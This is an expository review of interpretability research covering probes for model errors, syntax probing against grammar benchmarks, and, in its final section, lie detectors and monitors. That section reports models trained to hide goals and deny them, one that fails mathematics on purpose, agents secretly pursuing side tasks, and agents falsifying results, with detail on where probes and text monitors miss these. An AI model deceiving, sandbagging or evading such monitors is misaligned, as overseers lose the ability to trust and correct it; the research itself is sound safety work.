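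Steering toward "unknown" had a similar limit in Sadeghi and Becker's study. It made models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where they had been wrong and unsure. But when a correct answer had appeared among the model's other attempts, steering corrected only 3 to 11% of errors, about as many as steering in a random direction did.

Triage is different because the property the probe decodes is itself the answer. If the probe is reliable, a clinic can use its output directly, without steering the model. The clinic could also add a warning to the prompt. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried this in their word-pairing task by restating the pair the probe had decoded, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on average across six models.

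Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for such uses in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They call interpretability work actionable if it guides decisions toward a goal outside interpretability. Besides correcting the model during a run, a probe can be used to send doubtful cases to another system or to help a clinician decide when to override a recommendation. In one example they cite, researchers used a model's internal signals of truthfulness to select its training data, which reduced false statements.

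Orgad and colleagues also argue that these methods should have to outperform ordinary ones, such as better prompts and fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues tried a safety-focused prompt only on Steerling. They suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers likely errors to a person, which would work even if the model never used the decoded information. But since the first layer gives nearly the same accuracy, a text classifier that never reads the model's activations might work as well. Either monitor would need testing on many more real messages, because the study had only 12 that contained a hazard.

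## Grammar, and codes a linear probe misses

Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, and linear probes can read much of a sentence's grammatical structure from their activations. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and found almost no relation between how easily this structure can be probed in a model and how well the model does on tests of grammar. If models write grammatically because they represent this structure, the two should be related.

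### A tree and a pair of sentences

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In the sentence "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina," "prints" is linked to "aggravate" because it is the verb's subject. "Vase" is next to the verb but two links away from it in the tree, because it depends on "prints".

The main probe, called a structural probe, looks for these distances. It multiplies each word's activation vector h by a matrix B, chosen so that

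‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the number of links between words i and j. Connecting the words by the shortest predicted distances gives a tree, and the probe's score is the share of links it gets right. Agarwal and colleagues trained one such probe per layer on nearly 40,000 sentences and kept the best layer of each model. They also trained a variant with a more constrained matrix (the orthogonal probe) and a head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

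The behavioral test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. The partner of the sentence above is "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina." A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test has no instructions to misread and no reply to parse, which removes two common reasons for a gap between probe and behavior.

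### Comparing 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a line with one point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score + error.

Some models may have better activations than others, which could raise both scores. As a control, the researchers trained another probe to predict how similar two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. That task requires no knowledge of the tree. They trained the control probe at two layers because the best layer differed between probes.

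| Predictor of BLiMP accuracy | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model scoring ten points higher on the structural probe scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² corrects for chance fit and can fall below zero. The only predictor with a p-value below 0.05 is a control that uses no grammatical information.

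The paper's conclusion that probing does "not at all" predict these outcomes is too strong. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relation is still possible. The real uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same family.

The structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on only one of BLiMP's 13 kinds of grammatical contrast, the agreement of words such as "herself" with what they refer to. All the models scored above 90% on it. The control predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.30, so one such success is weak evidence. For subject–verb agreement, where the syntax tree should help most, all three syntax probes had slightly negative slopes that could easily be due to chance.

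### The same question inside one model

A comparison across models can fail to show that they rely on the syntax tree even if they all do. Some models might store the tree in a form that a linear probe decodes well, and others in a form it decodes badly. Probe scores would then vary for reasons unrelated to grammar, while each model might still make errors on exactly the sentences whose trees it got wrong.

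Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked within models, checking on four difficult sets of pairs whether the probe recovered the one link that matters, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40 to 60% of pairs for most models. The figure would be much the same if their successes were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the link 60% of the time and the model picks the right sentence 70% of the time, they would match by chance on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of pairs.

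They also compared scores for the whole tree between pairs a model got right and pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right. This test is less sensitive than the one for single links. A model that scores 98% makes 20 errors in a set of 1,000 pairs, and the sentences in a set come from templates, so their trees are alike. The probe also used only the correct sentence of each pair, while the model's choice depends on both.

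### Why the tree predicts so little

Most of the models' scores were between about 65 and 80% on the structural probe and between about 78 and 86% on BLiMP. When all the models have learned most of what a test measures, the remaining differences may be largely noise. Syntax probes also succeed very widely. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, found that probes identify syntactic information at similar rates for all kinds of construction.

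The tree may also be the wrong one to test for. Agarwal and colleagues used Universal Dependencies, a scheme designed to work across languages. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", the verb that must agree with "plays" is "have", but the scheme links "plays" to "alarmed". The researchers had to discard such sentences from the single-link test, which left only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets. A model could track agreement perfectly and still link different words than the scheme does.

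Or the models may build something like the tree but make little use of it when they choose a verb. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result "preempts" this causal question, but it doesn't, because differences in probe scores would still predict nothing if every model had an accurate tree and depended on it. Only an intervention can show whether models use the tree, and the evidence so far is mixed. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) erased the syntactic information that a probe had found, and this changed behavior in the predicted way for some combinations of model and probe but not others.

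### Probing for grammaticality itself

If the choice of tree were the main problem, a probe for grammaticality should follow behavior more closely. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained one on ordinary sentences and on copies damaged by adding, deleting or shuffling words. They tested it on BLiMP by checking which sentence of each pair it scored higher. Across six models, the probe was right on 80 to 88% of pairs, compared with 75 to 79% for a score based on the model's probabilities.

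Part of the probe's lead may come from a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues divided each sentence's log probability by its length. Agarwal and colleagues did not, and they report somewhat higher accuracy for an overlapping set of models. The lead also depends on the construction. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe beat probability by 20 points on words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, but lost by 8 points on sentences with omitted words.

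The two Gemma models had the most accurate probes but the lowest accuracy by probability. OLMo 3 had the least accurate probe and did about as well as any model by probability. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that a better-matched target doesn't guarantee that probe scores follow behavior.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, compared a much wider range of models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, computed from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested it on BLiMP, where it worked on 13% of the sets in the smallest model and 94% in the largest. In small models, the probe was up to 13 points less accurate than the model's probabilities at identifying the grammatical sentence,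 while in some larger ones it was up to 7 points more accurate.

The probe detects more than how probable a sentence is. When Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet connected the probe's direction to the model's representation of sentence structure. Neither study changed the activations to see whether the probabilities would change.

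### Reading the text or reading the answer

A probe's result may also depend on which tokens it uses. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether "The patient care for Adam" is grammatical. Other questions concerned stereotypes, reasoning, everyday knowledge and characters' beliefs. One linear probe predicted the correct answer from activations averaged over the text, to represent processing, and another used the output tokens, to represent production.

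Across models, tasks and prompts, the accuracy of the answers correlated with the output probe's accuracy at 0.62 and with the text probe's at −0.15. (These are values of Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed.) Moving the instruction, or replacing it with examples, changed the answers and the output probe but hardly affected the text probe. On individual BLiMP sentences the difference was smaller, with correlations of 0.56 for the output probe and 0.37 for the text probe.

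Some of this relation may be automatic, because the output tokens are the model's own answer. A probe that only detects the word "yes" after the model has written it can be right as often as the model is. Consistent with this explanation, the output probe agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers, where activations still largely identify the current word.

Waldis and colleagues then blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction. The models' accuracy fell by 58 points, but a probe on the output tokens remained accurate, losing only 3. The models had been right about 66% of the time, so the drop left them far below the 50% expected from guessing, and they must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. Waldis and colleagues note that the models may have lost their cues about the answer's format.

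Position therefore affects whether a probe tracks behavior, but it isn't the only factor. In the long-prompt task with two keys, a probe at the last token often recovered the right word when the model gave the wrong one. Position also can't easily explain the dependency-tree results. In a model that predicts the next word, every token of a BLiMP sentence contributes to the sentence's probability, so the structural probe was already applied to tokens that produce the behavior.

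### Computing with a property that no direction shows

A network can also do a task well using a property that a linear probe can't read. Subject–verb agreement is a small example. Let a be 1 if the subject is plural and b be 1 if the verb is plural. The sentence is ungrammatical when a and b differ, a relation called exclusive or.

| Sentence | a | b | max(0, a − b) | max(0, b − a) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
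| The key is lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The key are lost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The keys is lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The keys are lost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one layer stores a and b along two separate directions. As with the labels for Noor's beliefs, a linear probe for grammaticality can then classify at most three of the four sentences correctly. The next layer can detect the error with two units. One computes a − b, the other computes b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their sum is 1 when subject and verb disagree and 0 when they agree, so a linear probe on this layer's output can classify all four sentences correctly.

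A model could get every agreement pair in BLiMP right without representing grammaticality. To continue "The keys", it only has to represent that the subject is plural and make "are" more likely than "is". If a probe for grammaticality fails, the researcher may have chosen a property the task doesn't require.

The same example shows what we can learn from a successful probe. When an agreement pair changes only the verb or only the subject, a weighted sum of a and b always favors the same form of the changing word, so it gets half the pairs right if the singular and plural forms are correct equally often. The probes by Wang and colleagues got 88 to 97% of these pairs right, although they were trained only on cruder errors, so the models must already have combined the subject's number with the verb's.

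### Circles and spokes

Trained networks contain codes that don't fit on a single line. For example, the days of the week, numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, can be placed on a circle, with day d at the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7). Adding days then means moving around the circle. Friday is at 4/7 of a turn, and four more days add another 4/7, which makes one full turn plus 1/7, the position of Tuesday. A network can compute this rotation by multiplying coordinates, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

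A linear regression that predicts the day's number from these coordinates has an R² of at most 0.66. It puts Monday at 2.0 and Wednesday at 1.2, in the wrong order, because Monday has to be close to Sunday as well as Tuesday. But a linear classifier can identify any single day, since a straight line can separate one point on a circle from the others. Whether a linear probe succeeds depends on the labels it is trained to predict, as it did with "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

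*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent weekdays and months as circles, and shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists other shapes, including concentric layers in which a GRU, an older type of network, encodes a token's position.

The survey also reports that for some factual relations, such as country and capital, one linear formula converts a model's activations for the first item into those for the second. For others, such as company and chief executive, no such formula works well, although the model has learned those facts too. Linear formulas tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data.

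*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether activations move around the weekday circle. Points between Monday and Tuesday could represent something between the two days, or the context could have shifted all seven days together. To test this, the study took tens of thousands of passages ending in a weekday and substituted each of the other days, keeping the preceding text the same. If context explains the points in between, the code may be closer to seven separate directions, which linear classifiers can easily decode.

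Defenders of linear codes can also answer that a circle is two linear directions used together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are single, cleanly separated directions "almost certainly false", but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. The paper's explanation is that networks mostly multiply vectors by matrices and add constants, and these operations distort directions very little.

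*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can both store and make available linearly can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so lack of space is not an objection to linear codes either. The proof only shows what is possible, and the paper notes that the next layer has far too few neurons to read out every feature individually.

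Lee and colleagues argue that the general dispute has no answer as usually posed. No counterexample can refute the claim that some features are linear, because its defenders can always say that the counterexample wasn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose testing one feature at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset, and testing separately whether the model uses the information the probe decodes.

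### What a stronger probe finds

A nonlinear probe can read codes that a linear probe misses. A small neural network, for example, would easily detect the agreement error from a and b. But it would do so even if the language model stored a and b and never compared them, because the probe can learn the comparison from its own training labels. A probe as capable as a language model could even detect the error from the initial word vectors. Hewitt and Liang used random tags to expose a milder version of this problem, which also affects nonlinear probes for deception.

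Linear probes have a similar weakness. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a large enough set of nonlinear features, even random ones, makes almost any smooth property linearly readable. A high probe score may therefore reflect the network's size more than what it has learned. Probing an untrained network gives a baseline, as it did for Othello.

Researchers can check for a nonlinear code by increasing the probe's strength in small steps. When Waldis and colleagues added one and then two hidden layers to their probes, the pattern of results hardly changed, which makes a nonlinear code a less likely explanation for the weak link between the text probe and the answers. If a stronger probe finds much more information, an intervention can help show whether the model uses that information. The nonlinear probe for Othello boards passed such a test before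 anyone had found the linear code.

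## Lies and sabotage

In most of the cases so far, a model gave a wrong answer because it failed to use information it had. A model lies when it has the information but gives an answer that contradicts what it holds true. A person who reads only the output may be unable to detect the lie. Researchers train lie probes to detect the contradiction in the model's activations.

Detecting lies is harder than detecting truth. A model lies when what it says differs from what it believes. This is an exclusive-or relation, like the mismatch between a subject and a verb that don't agree. A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from two separate features, so it can detect lies in general only if the model has already compared what it says with what it believes.

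### What counts as a lie

Calling a statement a lie requires evidence of what the model believed. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood", which doesn't require intent to deceive. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts a statement that the model believes is false, given everything before the reply, including any reasoning the model wrote. The definition includes true statements that the model believes are false and excludes misleading statements that it believes.

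A model believes a statement, for their purposes, if any one of three tests says so:

- Contextual evidence: the text before the reply clearly establishes the statement. If a tool reports that a file is missing and the model tells the user that the file is there, it has stated a knowing falsehood.
- Neutral elicitation: the model affirms the statement once researchers remove a pressure to deny it, changing as little else as possible.
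- Training: the model did well on training data that it could have learned only by taking in the statement. This covers well-known facts as well as beliefs that researchers deliberately train into a model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the first test is enough to identify it, since anyone who reads the transcript can then label it. They call other falsehoods introspective. For example, when a model denies having a hidden goal, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the denial is false.

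Both tests can label an answer a lie when it isn't one. The long-prompt experiments showed that a small model can lose track of a fact stated earlier, and the first test would count the resulting mistake as a lie. The second test requires removing a pressure, which may change what the model believes as well as what it says.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises two objections to the third test, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) develops them further. First, a model trained to deny something may have learned the denial only as a reflex, without holding any belief that contradicts it. Second, proving that a model believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a new detector only on lies that some other method can find.

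### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Several later lie probes build on a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear probe to tell the model's activations in the two cases apart, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement. A statement might therefore stop at "The blue whale is the", before it was true or false, so the probe had to rely on how the instruction had changed the activations.

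The probe transferred well to some more realistic tests, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading, with AUROCs above 0.96. In a role-playing test, it caught 96% of lies at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. But Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the harmless replies, instead of each reply's average score. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it couldn't reveal the error.

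In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies by Gemma 2 9B. With the original instructions, the mean AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which the model had an incentive to lie about facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, including 23 pairs written for particular behaviors such as bluffing, evasion or concealment. The best single probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On the worst dataset, a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. They conclude that deception takes different forms inside the model, and that an organization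 should choose a probe for the kind that concerns it most.

The 0.797 overstates the benefit of choosing, because the researchers picked each winner using the same data they used to report its score. Their experiments on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, support the conclusion better. Probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Lies and honest replies are therefore easy to separate within most of these datasets, but the difference a probe learns on one may be useless on another.

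Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts in the training statements 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes capture an intent to deceive. But the honest and deceptive training examples contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction, so a probe could do just as well in training by detecting only that the model was told to deceive. Such a probe would fail on a model that lies without being told to.

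### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw) to study lies told without an instruction to lie. Each had a hidden behavior and denied it when asked. One group assumed that every user was a woman. When a user asked one of these models to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms. When asked whether it knew the user's gender, it said it had no information. In its written reasoning, it stated both the belief and the plan to deny it.

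To check whether the models had only learned a reflex, the researchers also asked new questions where the user's gender mattered but wasn't what the question asked about. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of these cases. This is reasonable evidence of a belief, though a model trained on examples of such reasoning might write out the reasoning without relying on it.

The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on the trained models' denials. The first follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second, Did-You-Lie, uses the activations where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses no activations, only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The figures are medians.

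| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained lies. Accuracy fell partly because of the thresholds, which the researchers had set so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers much more often than chance, even though the first probe's alarms were almost worthless.

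The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about gender in the prompt instead of training the model to follow them, the first probe still did no better than guessing, so it doesn't work for this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version and lost much of that accuracy only when the behavior came from fine-tuning, so training can make a probe less reliable even if nobody intends it to.

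A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favors a detector that reads reasoning. They conclude that lie detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### More data and stronger probes

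Hollinsworth and colleagues built a much larger training set, FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Honest and deceptive conversations both appear with honest and deceptive replies, so a probe can't identify the label from the earlier lie or the word "Yes" alone. It has to detect whether the reply fits what came before. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict the transcript or a well-known fact, so the same labels work for any competent model.

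They trained four kinds of probe, and the strongest ones are not linear. The simplest is an ensemble that averages six linear probes, each on a different layer. A second ensemble uses small neural networks. The third, called EFC, combines the layers and measures how their activations vary together over the last question and reply. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of that exchange. For the largest Qwen model in the study, the axial probe has about 7.3 million parameters and the linear ensemble has 24,582. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998, compared with an average of 0.925 for the six linear probes.

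To score a new transcript, the researchers usually add a question, run the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This removes much of the influence of anything that affects both runs equally. If the activations were just the sum of a part that depends on the conversation and a part that depends on the answer, the conversation's contribution to a linear probe's score would cancel, and the difference would be the same for every transcript. So if the difference does separate lies from honest replies, the model has probably done more than add the two parts together, as the exclusive-or argument requires.

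The main test used AI agents that worked on a user's task with software tools. In some runs, the system prompt also told the agent to pursue a second task in secret. A probe had to distinguish the steps after the agent began the hidden task from its earlier steps and from all steps in honest runs. In the SHADE-Arena test environment, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor, a language model that reads what the agent did. In a second environment, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

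The difference looks larger at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the EFC probe caught 73% of the hidden-task steps by the largest Qwen agent in SHADE-Arena, at least 25 percentage points more than a text monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. But when Kimi K3 was the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught slightly more steps by reading the text (65.1%) than the best probe did (64.5%).

Whether a linear probe is good enough depends on the agent:

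| Probe | Steps caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Steps caught, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Neural-network ensemble | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| EFC | 29.1% | 64.5% |

These figures are also for SHADE-Arena at a false-positive rate of 1%. The linear ensemble was the best probe for one agent and by far the worst for the other, although the axial probe had outperformed it on held-out FIBS data from both models. Some of the axial probe's advantage in training may therefore come from learning features of the FIBS dataset.

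The comparison with text monitors is uneven because the monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probes read the activations of an agent whose prompt contained the secret instruction. A detector that recognized only this instruction would give every step of a run the same score. Such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.73 for the largest Qwen agent in BashArena, based on the numbers of steps. The probes did better, so they must have detected more than the instruction, including roughly when the agent began to act on it. But the experiment doesn't show how well they would work on an agent that adopted a hidden task on its own.

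### The same denial from two models

The hidden-goal tests come closer to that situation, because the prompt contains no instruction to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney's model organisms and trained an eighth, which steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional cloud company and denies doing so. Another model, without that goal, gives the same denial truthfully. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, no monitor reading only the text could tell the two models apart. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagging 3% of the true ones.

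That model was the easiest of the eight. Across all eight, the axial probe distinguished a model's lies about its own goal from its honest denials of other goals with a median AUROC of 0.91, ranging from 0.63 to nearly 1. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught a median of 40% of the lies. The linear ensemble's median AUROC was 0.90, so the more complex axial probe had almost no advantage on this comparison.

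The models' own output probabilities did equally well. After a denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "No" and "Yes", which gave a median AUROC of 0.91 without a probe. So for most of the eight models, the output probabilities contained the information that the written denials concealed, much as P(True) revealed some facts that models didn't state.

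The eighth model is also a good control because it has the hidden goal only when the system prompt labels the user as an enterprise customer. When the label is "free", it answers questions about chips normally, and its denial is true. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 for the false denials and 0.745 for the true ones, both compared with honest denials of other goals. The question was on the same topic in both cases, so the score would not have dropped so far if the probe responded only to the topic. But 0.745 is still above the 0.5 expected by chance, which suggests that the topic, or some trace of the hidden goal, also affects the score.

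In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models an answer key that changed their choice on a multiple-choice question, then asked whether they would have given the same answer without it. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both the axial probe and the output probabilities almost always detected the false "Yes". In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that, in two smaller models, even a linear probe could detect whether a hint had caused the answer. Monitors that read automatically written descriptions of the same activations recovered little of this information.

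### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Cooney and colleagues found that lie probes were weak on hidden goals, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that they were often strong. The table gives AUROCs for the seven models that both studies used. "Direct" means the probe reads the denial itself, with the model's reasoning still in the context. "Two answers" means the researchers removed the reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two possible answers.

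| Models | Did-You-Lie | FIBS, one-layer linear, direct | FIBS, axial, direct | FIBS, linear ensemble, two answers | FIBS, axial, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with goals such as self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Two that assume the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One that fails mathematics on purpose | 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
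| Median of all seven | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement in the direct readings came from the axial probe, not the larger training set. One-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so even the best improved on Did-You-Lie by only 0.11.

How the experimenter questions the model seems to matter just as much as the probe. On the first four models, linear probes scored at most 0.80, but they reached 0.90 when the researchers averaged six of them and compared two answers, nearly matching the axial probe. A stronger probe may therefore be unnecessary if the experimenter asks a suitable question.

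The written reasoning also helps in the direct readings because it states the hidden goal, so the denial contradicts something in the context, as in the training data. For the two models that assume the user's gender, the axial probe's AUROC fell from 0.95 with the reasoning to 0.82 without it, which is no better than Did-You-Lie. The improvement on the first four models is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the reasoning.

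The studies also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested their effects separately. Cooney's honest answers were replies to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used honest denials of other hidden goals. Cooney's figures average over two base models, and the FIBS figures cover one. Both studies kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal, so neither provides much evidence about a model that lies without writing down what it knows.

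### Belief or something that accompanies it?

A probe can do well on many tests of lying by detecting something that usually comes with a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier linear probes to find out how often this happens. Three models played characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and produced 8,916 replies, half in character and half as the ordinary assistant. A character's reply counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as an assistant.

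Von Klinski and colleagues count falsehoods told in character as lies because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role, though one could object that an actor isn't lying. Many of the probes failed to flag these falsehoods, especially when the researchers placed both the true and the false reply after the character's system prompt, so that the prompt no longer distinguished them.

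Three further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and something else:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- The character's belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, but doesn't tell the model to say it.
- Compliance: the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]" is false but follows it.

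Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests, but a new linear probe passed all three. Von Klinski and colleagues had trained it on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions. At least for these tests, the earlier probes failed because of their training data, not because they were linear.

The FIBS probes avoid some of these problems. An instruction to deceive can't explain the hidden-goal results, because the prompts contained none. When the researchers removed the reasoning, contradiction with the context couldn't explain the results either. Likelihood is harder to rule out. Comparing "Yes" with "No" may partly measure which answer the model assigns a higher probability, which would explain why the output probabilities had about the same median AUROC as the probes. But the two measures differ on some models. On the two that assume the user's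 gender, the output probabilities had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, well above the axial probe's. Running the FIBS probes on von Klinski's likelihood test would help settle whether they partly measure likelihood.

On the model that fails mathematics on purpose, the axial probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the example to make the model believe that it had the hidden goal. But the example also contradicted the model's denial, and this may explain the improvement, because the probe had been trained on contradictions of that kind.

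On 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models are known to answer falsely, all four FIBS probes separated false from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. No experimenter had prompted or fine-tuned the models to lie. However, a language model had labeled the answers by reading them, and the researchers discarded the 81 to 92% that it did not rate as extremely false or extremely truthful. The remaining answers must therefore be easy to tell apart by their wording alone, so the high AUROCs are weak evidence that the probes detected a belief.

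*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe can detect deception accurately without access to the liar's beliefs. It used records of Gemini agents working under pressure, some of which had falsified their results. The researchers couldn't access Gemini's activations, so they ran the records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, though it can only have used what GLM extracted from the text. A similar score on a model's own activations therefore would not prove that a probe had detected the model's beliefs.

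Tiwari and colleagues ran their intervention experiments on Gemma 2 9B while it was instructed to answer deceptively. In these experiments, a truth probe and the model's answers relied mostly on different features. Removing the features that the probe and the model shared changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so these features influenced the answers mainly by making "True" more likely. Removing them did not make the model honest, since its accuracy, which was 40% under these instructions, did not improve.

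Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe affected the answers less but changed the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. A lie probe's score could therefore change because of features that have little to do with what the model says. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't test their probes this way.

### How many alarms are real

Even a probe that does read beliefs can be nearly useless as an alarm if lies are rare. Let q be the share of replies that are lies, r the share of lies that the probe catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

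r·q / (r·q + f·(1 − q)).

Suppose the probe catches 80% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one reply in 10,000 is a lie. A million replies then contain 100 lies, of which the probe catches 80. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest replies. Only 80 of its 10,079 alarms, or 0.8%, are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 7% of alarms would be real. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008% for half of them to be real.

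A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance at such strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept*, the probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught 56.8% of the records with falsified results at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. These false-positive rates are per turn, and an agent takes many turns. Honest runs by the largest Qwen agent in BashArena averaged 78 steps. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of steps at random, it would raise at least one false alarm in 54% of runs of that length. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the share smaller.

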